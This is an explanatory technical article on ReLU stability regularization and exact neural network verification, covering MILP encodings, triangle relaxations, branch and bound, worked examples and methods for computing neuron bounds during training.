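# ReLU stability regularization for faster exact neural network verification

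## Exact verification and stable neurons

ReLU stability regularization is a technique for training neural networks so that a program can verify them faster. Verifying a network means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified on every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample of inputs. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They objected that existing verification programs were too slow, and that Reluplex, one of the best known, was too slow to verify even a small network for recognizing handwritten digits.

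### The robustness question

A classification network takes a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs a₁, …, aₙ of the layer before it by learned weights, sums the products and adds a learned constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron then outputs max(0, z). When z is positive, the neuron is active and passes z on unchanged. When z is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. The last layer has no ReLUs. It produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. This description also covers convolutional networks, because a fully connected layer with suitable weights can reproduce any convolutional layer. The discussion below focuses mostly on the ReLUs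 because everything else in the network is linear.

These networks are prone to adversarial examples: inputs that differ imperceptibly from one the network gets right, and that it gets wrong, often with high confidence. To turn this into a question with a definite answer, fix a test image x with correct label y, and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel. The input region is then the set of all images x′ whose every pixel lies within ε of the same pixel in x. The local robustness question is whether any x′ in that region makes the network predict a class other than y. In terms of the class scores f, it comes down to the sign of one number:

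the minimum, over all x′ in the region and all classes j other than y, of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′)

If the minimum is positive, the network classifies every image in the region correctly. If it is negative, the image that attains it is an adversarial example. Images in MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits used in many of these experiments, have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so the region is a 784-dimensional box with too many points to check one by one.

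Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define a property by two sets, X and Y, and require the output to lie in Y whenever the input lies in X. Robustness is one such property, and so are safety limits on the output of a network that controls a physical system. Xiao and colleagues expect their technique to help with other properties of this form for the same reasons, though their experiments cover only robustness.

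### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and exact verifiers

An attack searches the region for an adversarial example, typically by following gradients of the network's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual strong attack. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the region contains none. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports that, for a digit classifier at ε = 0.3, PGD succeeded on 19.70% of the test images, while the paper's verifier found adversarial examples for 24.12%.

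Incomplete verifiers try to prove that an image is robust. They replace the exact set of outputs that the network can produce over the region with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no wrong prediction, the image is proven robust. If it does contain one, the verifier returns "unknown", because the wrong prediction may come from the network itself or only from the approximation. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation uses interval arithmetic, which computes each layer's lower and upper bounds from those of the previous layer.

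Given enough time, an exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Many current exact verifiers use branch and bound, which computes a bound on the property and, where the bound is too loose, splits the problem into cases and repeats. Tjeng and colleagues encode the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with a general-purpose solver.

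*E-Globe* (2026) classifies gradient attacks as incomplete verification because attacks, like incomplete verifiers, leave some cases undecided. Separating the two is more useful here, since an attack can only refute robustness and a relaxation of the kind just described can only prove it.

Exact verification can be slow because the problem is NP-complete, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, cites a theoretical result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact verifier certifies.

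Exact verifiers therefore run under a time limit, including in the field's annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample, which the organizers can check by running the network once, whereas a proof of robustness has no such quick check.

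### True accuracy and provable accuracy

The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images for which it predicts the correct class throughout the region. An attack gives an upper bound on this number, since every image on which it succeeds is not robust, and an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound, since every image it certifies is robust.

For one MNIST classifier from Tjeng and colleagues, PGD at ε = 0.1 broke 4.11% of the test images, so the true robust accuracy could be at most 95.89%. The best earlier incomplete verifier had certified all but 5.82%, so the robust accuracy had to be at least 94.18%. The exact verifier decided every image and found 4.38% not robust, so the true figure is 95.62%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is 27 non-robust images that PGD failed to break and 144 robust images that the incomplete verifier failed to certify.

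For another of Tjeng and colleagues' classifiers, with only 500 ReLUs, the verifier found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images, certified 69.19%, and reached its 1,200-second limit on the remaining 16% or so. An incomplete verifier designed for that network certified 372 images on which the exact one ran out of time. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. However, a longer limit lets the complete verifier decide more images, whereas extra time does not improve the results of a fixed relaxation.

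This is why papers on exact verification report provable accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within the time limit. Xiao and colleagues allow 120 seconds per image, but limits differ a good deal between studies. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses an exact verifier to check explanations of how networks compute their outputs. It allows 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and counts queries not resolved in that time as unknown. These make up between 1% and 5% of instances in its main results.

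Provable accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so a very robust network can still score badly if the verifier is too slow on it. When a training method raises provable accuracy, the network may have become more robust, or the verifier may be finishing more often without any gain in robustness. The number of timeouts helps distinguish the two cases.

### Stable and unstable neurons

For networks of the same size, verification time depends largely on how many ReLUs can switch between on and off inside the input region. Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation z, so that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region.

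If l ≥ 0, the neuron is stable-active. It outputs z everywhere in the region, so a verifier can replace it with the identity function. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable-inactive, and a verifier can replace it with zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and an exact verifier may have to consider its on and off cases separately. If every neuron were stable, the network would be a linear function on the region, and the robustness question would be easy to answer.

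Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region. For example, a neuron with two pixels as inputs might have pre-activation z = x₁ − x₂. If each pixel can change by up to ε, z can change by up to 2ε in either direction.

| Image (x₁, x₂) | Radius ε | Bounds l and u | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.6 | stable-active |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.1 | −0.6 and −0.2 | stable-inactive |
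| (0.5, 0.45) | 0.1 | −0.15 and 0.25 | unstable |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.2 and 1.0 | unstable |

All four rows show the same neuron with the same weights, but its state changes when the image moves or the radius widens. The neuron is stable around both (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6), though it is on around one image and off around the other. A neuron could therefore be stable around every image in a test set and still help the network tell the images apart. Local stability around every image does not make the classifier linear.

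Stability over the whole input domain is a much stronger property than verification around one image at a time requires. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) look for neurons that keep one state for every valid input, which for MNIST means every possible setting of the 784 pixels. They can remove or merge such neurons without changing what the network computes.

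Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* that regions can also shrink when a verifier splits a problem. Once it assumes, say, that one neuron is on, only part of the original region remains, and other neurons may be stable on that part. Their verifier looks for these neurons as it runs and skips the splits they would have needed.

The bounds l and u are computed and may be loose, so a stable neuron can look unstable. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 is stable-active, but it looks unstable under bounds of −0.2 and 0.8, which are also valid. Duong and colleagues show this in a tiny network. A quick approximation gives one neuron bounds of −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming, which is slower but tighter, raises the lower bound to 0, showing that the neuron is stable-active. It also tightens the bounds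 of a neighbour in the same layer from −0.42 and 0.16 to −0.3 and 0.09, but these still allow both signs.

Valid bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable but never the reverse, so a count of unstable neurons based on bounds is an upper limit on the real count. Serra and colleagues note that two inputs, one that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off, are enough to show that it is unstable, while a proof of stability has to cover every input in the region. When splitting, a verifier has to treat a neuron as unstable until it has bounds that show otherwise, even if the neuron is in fact stable.

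### Training a network to be easy to verify

The number of unstable neurons depends heavily on how a network is trained. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1, both with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. One was trained with certified training, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss in the input region, and had an average of about 121 possibly unstable neurons per image. The other was trained with adversarial training, which feeds the network inputs perturbed to raise its loss, and had about 546. The share of images with a known adversarial example was nearly the same for both, a little over 4%. Robustness and stability are therefore separate properties, and a robust network can still be hard to verify. At the end of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues suggested adding a term during training that increases the number of locally stable ReLUs.

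At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng, Nur Muhammad Shafiullah and Aleksander Mądry, all at MIT, proposed designing training and verification together. They observed that people normally train a network first and worry about verifying it afterwards. They singled out two properties that make a network easier to verify: sparse weights (many of them zero) and stable ReLUs. They used standard methods to make the weights sparse. To make more ReLUs stable, they devised a new penalty, computed from l and u, and added it to the usual training loss.

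Certified training usually pairs a training method with one particular verification method. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who tested each of two certification methods on a network trained for the other and found provable robustness below 10% in both cases. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch in newer experiments. An exact verifier gives correct answers however the network was trained, so a penalty that only reduces the verifier's work should, in principle, combine with any training procedure and any exact verifier. Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments with only one verifier, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For other verifiers, the claim rests on the argument that they too have to branch on unstable neurons.

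Later work treats "verification-friendly" training as a goal in its own right. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) require such a network to be easier to verify and more robust than a conventionally trained one, and about as accurate. The accuracy requirement matters because a network that gives the same answer to every input is trivial to verify but useless.

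Duong and colleagues raise a different objection, that methods of this kind produce and verify a new network instead of verifying the original. This matters little to a developer who has yet to train the final model, provided the new network is good enough to use. But someone who has to verify a network already in service needs a faster verifier, because a training penalty does not help them.

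## Why unstable neurons slow the verifier down

An exact verifier has to account for both behaviours of every unstable neuron, which takes extra work. In the MILP encoding that Tjeng and colleagues use, each unstable neuron adds a yes-or-no variable to the problem, while a stable neuron adds none.

### The MILP encoding of one ReLU

Take a neuron with pre-activation z, valid bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, and output a = max(0, z). A linear program cannot contain a maximum, so the encoding adds a binary variable d, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and replaces the maximum with four linear inequalities:

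a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·d

a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

The two values of d reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly. If d = 0, the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, which together with the first gives a = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth reduces to z ≥ l, which already holds. If d = 1, the fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with the second gives a = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to z ≤ u, which also already holds.

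For a stable neuron, d can take only one value. If u is negative, d = 1 would require a to be at least 0 and at most u, which is impossible. If l is positive, d = 0 would require a to be at most 0 and at least z, which is impossible because z is positive. The verifier therefore replaces d and the inequalities with a = 0 for a stable-inactive neuron or a = z for a stable-active one.

The weighted sums, biases and pixel limits are linear, so they need no binary variables. Apart from those for unstable neurons, the only binary variables are one for each wrong class that might get the highest score. The verifier can drop a class when the bounds show that another class always scores higher.

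The verifier has to compute l and u before it can encode the neurons. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose bounds. They then solve linear programs for tighter bounds only on neurons that still look unstable, and stop once a bound determines the sign of the neuron's input, because further tightening would not change the encoding. Build time includes the time spent computing bounds, and solve time is the time the solver spends on the finished problem. Unstable neurons add to both. For the certified MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs described earlier, the mean build time was 3.44 seconds and the mean solve time was 0.08 seconds. Using linear programs for every neuron from the start raised the mean build time to 7.66 seconds and left the solve time almost the same.

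### The triangle relaxation

A MILP is hard to solve because d has to be a whole number. If d may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which a solver can handle quickly. However, the relaxed problem allows outputs the neuron cannot produce.

To see which ones, eliminate d. The third inequality requires d to be at least a/u. Because l is negative, the fourth is loosest when d is as small as possible, so put d = a/u into it and rearrange:

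a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this constraint defines a triangle in the plane of z and a, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains it, so no linear constraints on z and a alone could be tighter. Tjeng and colleagues point out that constraints that also involve the neuron's inputs can be tighter.

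The relaxation is furthest from the truth at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0 but the triangle allows anything up to

−ul/(u − l)

The largest gap is 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and about 0.09 with bounds of −0.1 and 1. The gap is always smaller than the distance from zero to the nearer bound, so a neuron whose bounds barely cross zero loosens the relaxation only slightly, even though it still counts as one unstable neuron.

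Tjeng and colleagues tested how much the width of the triangles matters. Several earlier verifiers had used symmetric bounds, −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For a neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 1, that widens the gap from 0.09 to 0.5. When they used symmetric bounds in their own verifier on the classifier above, the mean number of linear programs it solved in its search rose from 1.91 to 1,279, and the mean build time rose from 3.44 to 4,465 seconds. Loose bounds in one layer also lead to looser bounds in the next, where more neurons then look unstable.

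### Branch and bound

Let m be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. This margin has to be positive everywhere in the region. When the relaxation is too loose to settle whether it is, the verifier divides the problem as follows.

1. Compute a lower bound on m with the relaxation. If the bound is positive, this problem is proved.
2. If it isn't, look for a real counterexample, for instance by running an attack. If one turns up, stop, because the network is not robust.
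3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the problem in two. One subproblem adds the assumption z ≥ 0 and replaces the neuron with a = z. The other adds z ≤ 0 and replaces it with a = 0.
4. Repeat from step 1 on each subproblem. The original property holds once every subproblem has a positive bound.

Each split removes one triangle relaxation from each subproblem, so the bounds tend to improve. A subproblem with no unstable neurons left is a linear program that can be solved exactly, which is why the method is complete. A MILP solver such as Gurobi, which Tjeng and colleagues use, also works by branch and bound, fixing one binary variable at a time to 0 or 1.

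Newer verifiers mostly replace the linear programs with faster ways to compute bounds. One example is α,β-CROWN, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list in first place in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and passes these lines back through the network on a GPU. It combines this with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it can also use the MILP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues.

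*Learning to Split* (2025) calls an assignment of on or off to every ReLU an activation pattern. If U neurons are unstable, the verifier has to check 2^U patterns in the worst case, because each stable neuron is fixed on or off. Twenty unstable neurons give about a million patterns, and a hundred give about 10^30.

### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show all of this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

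z₁ = x + 0.5, a₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x − 0.5, a₂ = max(0, z₂)

m = a₁ − a₂ + 0.1

The task is to prove that m is always positive. A person can see this at once because z₁ is always larger than z₂, so a₁ is never smaller than a₂, and m is at least 0.1. But the verifier treats each neuron separately. It computes a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for z₁ and −1.5 to 0.5 for z₂, so both neurons are unstable.

To find the smallest m that the relaxation allows, make a₁ as small and a₂ as large as their triangles permit. The smallest a₁ is max(0, x + 0.5). The largest a₂ is 0.5(x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2, which simplifies to 0.25(x + 1). The minimum is at x = −0.5, where a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.125:

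m = 0 − 0.125 + 0.1 = −0.025

The proof fails, though there is no counterexample. At x = −0.5 the real network has a₂ = 0 and m = 0.1.

Two-line bounds like those α,β-CROWN uses can do no better here. They replace the two lower edges of a₁'s triangle with a single line, and the resulting bound depends on that line's slope. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.4, and the best slope, 0.25, gives −0.025 again. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to its optimization of these slopes.

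The verifier now splits on the second neuron. If it is off, a₂ = 0 and m = a₁ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If it is on, x is at least 0.5, so the first neuron must be on too, and m = (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) + 0.1 = 1.1. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete after three problems, the original and its two halves.

Suppose the verifier instead splits on the first neuron and keeps the bounds on z₂ that it computed at the start. With the first neuron off, x is at most −0.5, but the old triangle still allows a₂ = 0.125 at x = −0.5, which gives a bound of −0.025. With the first neuron on, x is at least −0.5, and the same point gives the same bound. The split hasn't improved the bound, so the verifier has to split both halves again on the second neuron, for a total of seven problems. Because the choice of neuron affects how many problems the verifier has to solve, *Learning to Split*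 trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning.

A verifier that recomputes its bounds after the split avoids the extra work. When x is at most −0.5, z₂ is at most −1, so the second neuron is stable-inactive and m = 0.1. When x is at least −0.5, z₂ ranges from −1 to 0.5, the triangle is narrower, and the bound is again 0.1.

Finally, changing the second neuron's bias from −0.5 to −1 makes z₂ = x − 1, which is never positive in the region. The neuron is then stable-inactive, and m = a₁ + 0.1 is at least 0.1 without any split. But the change also alters the network's output. At x = 1, m rises from 1.1 to 1.6 because the second neuron no longer cancels the growth of the first. Training that makes a neuron stable in this way removes the neuron's contribution inside the region.

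### Why searches usually end early

The worst case of 2^U is a long way from what verifiers usually encounter. Tjeng and colleagues recorded how many nodes of the search tree their solver explored, with one linear program per node. These are their results for five MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1, averaged over the test images:

| Training and size | Unstable ReLUs | Wrong classes ruled out by bounds | Nodes explored | Total time |
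|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, 4,804 ReLUs | 121 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 s |
| Adversarial, 4,804 ReLUs | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 135.7 s |
| Certified, 48,064 ReLUs | 312 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 46.3 s |
| Certified by another method, 500 ReLUs | 298 | 0.0 | 4,641 | 312.4 s |
| Adversarial, 400 ReLUs | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 s |

For the network with 546 unstable neurons, 2^546 is about 10^164. The longest search on it explored 50,360 nodes, although the 1,200-second limit cut some searches short. The median was zero, so the solver got its answer without branching for at least half the images. The median was also zero for three of the other four networks, and 39 for the fourth.

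Several things keep the search small. The first bound is often good enough. When it isn't, a positive bound on a subproblem lets the verifier skip every activation pattern below it. This happened in the worked example when the second neuron was off and the first was still unstable. Many patterns are also impossible. In the example, no x turns the first neuron off and the second on, so only three of the four patterns can occur.

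Verifiers can also reuse results from subproblems they have already proved. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a method that identifies which combination of neuron states made such a proof possible and adds a constraint that excludes that combination everywhere else in the search. The method can find hundreds of useful constraints during a search.

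A few images, however, needed far more nodes than average. On the adversarially trained network with 4,804 ReLUs, 90% of images needed at most 201 nodes, but 1% needed more than 20,000. The solver ran out of time on about 3% of the images.

### Testing whether instability is the cause

The table only loosely supports the idea that unstable neurons slow verification. The third and fourth networks have similar numbers of unstable neurons, 312 and 298, but the solver explored an average of 8 nodes for the third and 4,641 for the fourth. Tjeng and colleagues found that time also depends on how many wrong classes the bounds can rule out, which was nearly seven for the third network and none for the fourth. A network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, had 1,906 unstable neurons per image and took only 15 seconds on average to verify, though it misclassified 73% of the test images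 even without perturbation.

These networks differ in size, training and robustness, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of instability. A better test keeps the network's function fixed and changes only how many neurons the verifier finds unstable.

In one ablation, Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds l and u over all valid images instead of over the small box around the test image, and applied the box only when solving the final problem. The network and the property being verified stayed the same, but the verifier could prove fewer neurons stable. The mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the mean number of nodes rose from 1.9 to 650. This is strong evidence that tighter bounds speed up verification. The ablation doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from having more unstable neurons, because looser bounds also widen the triangles of neurons that were already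 unstable.

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, ASE 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that takes an existing verification problem and turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. The correct answer therefore stays the same, and any extra difficulty comes from the way the network is written.

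A simple identity shows that such a change is possible. (It is an illustration, not necessarily ReluSplitter's own construction.) For any z,

z = 0.4 + max(0, z − 0.4) − max(0, 0.4 − z)

If z ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, a ReLU with pre-activation z is stable-active. Replacing its input z with the equal expression 0.4 + ReLU(z − 0.4) − ReLU(0.4 − z) leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. However, the two added ReLUs are unstable because their pre-activations range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the verifier must handle two more triangle relaxations.

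Li and Nguyen report that ReluSplitter makes existing benchmarks significantly harder for state-of-the-art verifiers, and VNN-COMP 2026 included a set of ReluSplitter problems. This is the most direct evidence that instability slows verification, because ReluSplitter adds instability without changing the network's function or true robustness. Removing unstable neurons by training may not speed up verification by a similar amount, though, because the network may depend on their instability, unlike the instability ReluSplitter adds.

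Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, tried to save computing time by stopping runs that were unlikely to finish within the time limit. They ran three branch-and-bound verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to eleven benchmarks each, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. Every ten seconds, a classifier made of 200 decision trees predicted whether the verifier would finish in time. Its inputs included the number of unstable neurons, the first bounds, the result of an attack, and measures of the search so far, such as the number of subproblems and the share already proved.

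When the classifier stopped a run only if it was at least 99% confident of a timeout, it caught 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the problems that the verifier would have solved. The verifiers needed only 36% of the original running time and solved nearly as many problems. On one benchmark of 500 problems, the verifiers solved most problems either quickly or not at all. Each verifier solved between 176 and 193 problems, and only 11 to 15 of those took longer than ten seconds.

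The number of unstable neurons, however, contributed little to the predictions. The best predictors were measures of the search tree. Kaulen and colleagues note that the number of unstable neurons limits how deep the tree can grow, and they suppose that it mattered little because no verifier came near that limit within 600 seconds.

There are other reasons not to read this result as evidence against stability training. The study trained a separate classifier for each benchmark and verifier, and each benchmark used a single network. The result therefore concerns which images are hard for one network, whereas stability training is meant to make one network easier to verify than another. The evaluation also left out problems that the verifier solved in the first ten seconds, where having few unstable neurons may have helped most. Finally, the classifier also had the first bound as an input,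 and that bound already reflects how much the triangle relaxations loosen it.

Still, the number of unstable neurons is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Xiao and colleagues found that solve time depended mainly on the number of binary variables and the total number of variables, but that some problems with few binary variables took a long time. They left the explanation to future work. Two of their MNIST networks had the same architecture and about 101 unstable neurons per image, but the mean solve time was 0.49 seconds for the one they trained and verified at ε = 0.1 and 2.78 seconds for the one at ε = 0.3.

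Sparse weights also speed up verification. When Xiao and colleagues added a training step that set very small weights to zero, the mean number of unstable neurons fell only from 505 to 503, but the mean solve time fell from 22 to 12 seconds. If an experiment makes weights sparser and neurons more stable at the same time, the whole speedup therefore can't be attributed to stability.

### Stable neurons that appear during the search

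Verifiers themselves can also reduce the number of unstable neurons. In the worked example, assuming that the first neuron was off made the second one stable, but a verifier could use this only if it recomputed its bounds. Two recent verifiers build on this idea.

VeriStable, a verifier by Duong and colleagues, looks for newly stable neurons as it runs. Its search is based on programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. It tightens the bounds again each time it assumes a neuron is on or off, and when a set of assumptions rules out any counterexample, it records this as a new logical rule.

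The tiny network in their paper, in which linear programming proved one neuron stable-active, shows the effect on the proof. The property is that one output always exceeds another, so the verifier needs a positive lower bound on the difference. The quick approximation gives a bound of −0.1663. Tightening the neuron bounds, before any split, raises it to −0.0942. VeriStable then splits on another neuron. When that neuron is inactive, the bound is 0.0001, which is just enough to prove the property, so only the active case needs further work.

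Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solves 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends. That figure reflects the combined effect of finding stable neurons, searching several branches in parallel, and restarting stuck searches, so it does not measure what stability alone contributes.

Recomputing bounds is slow because a search may create many thousands of subproblems, each with bounds for every neuron in the network. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) say in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers therefore usually compute the bounds of the hidden layers once, at the start, and keep them. When the bounds were kept this way in the worked example, splitting on the first neuron achieved nothing.

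Clip-and-Verify uses each split to shrink the input region. For example, the neuron from the first section has pre-activation z = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.55. If the verifier assumes that the neuron is off, then x₁ ≤ x₂. This means x₁ can be at most 0.55, the upper limit of x₂, and x₂ must be at least 0.4, the lower limit of x₁. The verifier can then update the bounds of the other neurons by putting these tighter limits into formulas it already has. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues give a time of 0.3 seconds per subproblem for this kind of update, compared with 10 seconds for computing all the bounds again.

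With hundreds of pixels, one constraint may hardly shrink the box, because the other pixels can compensate for a change in any one of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore also have a slower version that finds the tightest bound on each neuron under both the box and the constraint. With a single constraint, this requires optimizing only one number, however many pixels there are. With several constraints, the method adjusts one such number at a time. In their comparison, this version took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, at similar accuracy.

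Clip-and-Verify cut the number of subproblems by 96% in some cases. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the last two competitions, so α,β-CROWN already gets some of the benefit of stable neurons on networks not trained for stability.

Methods of this kind find neurons that are stable on part of the region, and the verifier usually has to make a split before there is a smaller part to examine. If a neuron takes both signs over the original region, even the tightest bound won't make it stable there. Training, however, can change the weights so that the neuron keeps one sign over the whole region, which improves the first bound and may remove the need to search. Training also happens once, whereas the verifier has to repeat its search for every image.

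Xiao and colleagues measured speedups of 4 to 13 times on MNIST from their stability penalty, but they used a MILP verifier that predates both VeriStable and Clip-and-Verify. The same penalty might help less with a verifier that already finds many stable neurons during its search. It might instead help more, if starting with fewer unstable neurons means that each split settles more of those that remain.

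## Computing neuron bounds during training

The stability penalty depends on l and u, so training needs both bounds for every neuron, around every image, at every step. A verifier can use a slow method because it computes the bounds once per image, but training must recompute them after every batch because the weights change. Xiao and colleagues made 70 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images. At the verifier's typical build time of 5 seconds per image, computing the bounds for those passes would take about eight months.

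Training also needs gradients, which show how adjusting each weight slightly would change l and u. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of estimating the bounds, from values the network has already computed to the linear relaxations that modern verifiers use.

### Observed values

The estimator that needs the least computation uses a neuron's lowest and highest pre-activations over the batch as l and u. The ordinary forward pass already computes these values, so the estimator adds almost no work. However, it measures whether the neuron switches between images, while verification depends on whether the neuron switches within the region around one image. If a neuron is on around every image of a 3 and off around every image of a 7, it looks unstable, although no verifier would have to split on it. The estimate can also make a neuron look stable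 because it is on for the whole batch, even if a small perturbation of one image would turn it off.

Another estimator samples neighbours within ε of each image and runs extra forward passes on them. These neighbours come from the correct region, but random sampling explores very little of it when it has hundreds of dimensions. Take a neuron with 784 inputs whose weights are all 1 or −1. The worst perturbation changes its pre-activation by 784ε. If each pixel changes by an independent, uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the total change is ε√(784/3), or about 16ε. The neuron is therefore unstable if its pre-activation is 100ε at the original image, but a random neighbour would show this only if it lowered the pre-activation by about six standard deviations.

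### Naive interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic covers the whole region instead of a sample. Suppose that each output aₖ of the previous layer lies between pₖ and qₖ. Let wₖ⁺ = max(wₖ, 0) and wₖ⁻ = min(wₖ, 0), so that at least one of the two is zero. Then a neuron with bias b has the bounds

l = b + Σ (wₖ⁺pₖ + wₖ⁻qₖ)

u = b + Σ (wₖ⁺qₖ + wₖ⁻pₖ)

The lower bound l combines positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest. The upper bound u does the opposite. In the first layer, the input bounds are pₖ = xₖ − ε and qₖ = xₖ + ε. After the ReLU, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), which become p and q for the next layer.

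These formulas use only weighted sums and maxima with zero, like an ordinary forward pass. Standard software can therefore compute their gradients automatically, as Tsay (2026) points out in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. Tsay trains small networks to replace a computationally demanding function in an optimization problem, and uses the same bounds to make that problem easier to solve.

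Subtracting one formula from the other gives the width of the interval:

u − l = Σ |wₖ|(qₖ − pₖ)

The widths therefore compound from layer to layer. If a neuron has 100 inputs, each with an interval of width 0.1, and every weight has size 0.2, its own interval has width 2.

In the first layer, no method can improve on these bounds because, as Tjeng and colleagues explain, the pixels vary independently, so one image can have every pixel at its worst value. In later layers, a neuron's inputs all depend on the same pixels and may be unable to reach their limits together, which naive interval arithmetic does not account for.

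### Cancelling terms through active neurons

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and

z₁ = x + 2

z₂ = −x + 2

z₃ = a₁ + a₂

Naive intervals give 2 to 3 for z₁ and 1 to 2 for z₂, and therefore 3 to 5 for z₃. But z₃ could equal 3 only if x were 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. Both neurons are always active, so a₁ = z₁ and a₂ = z₂, and

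z₃ = (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4

The two x terms cancel, and both bounds become 4. These tighter bounds can change whether a neuron looks stable. If z₃ had a bias of −3.5 and fed another ReLU, its true value would be 0.5 everywhere. The naive bounds would be −0.5 and 1.5, so the penalty would act on a neuron that is already stable.

Their improved interval arithmetic applies this cancellation to whole layers. If the bounds prove that a neuron in the previous layer is active, the method replaces its output with the weighted sum that produced it. Multiplying the two layers' weight matrices does this for all such neurons at once and lets matching terms cancel. The method then repeats the substitution layer by layer back to the input. For neurons not proven active, it keeps the naive interval.

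### Symbolic intervals and linear relaxations

Symbolic intervals store each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear combinations of the network's inputs whenever possible, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). During training, Xu and colleagues convert these expressions to numbers only when they need to know whether a neuron is stable.

Unstable neurons are harder to handle because their outputs are not linear. If the second neuron in the example is changed to z₂ = −x + 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the true range of z₃ becomes 2.5 to 3. Improved interval arithmetic can still substitute x + 2 for a₁, but it uses only the bounds 0 and 0.5 for a₂, so it gives 2 to 3.5, the same as naive intervals. The verifier Neurify addresses this by keeping part of the dependence on the inputs even for unstable neurons.

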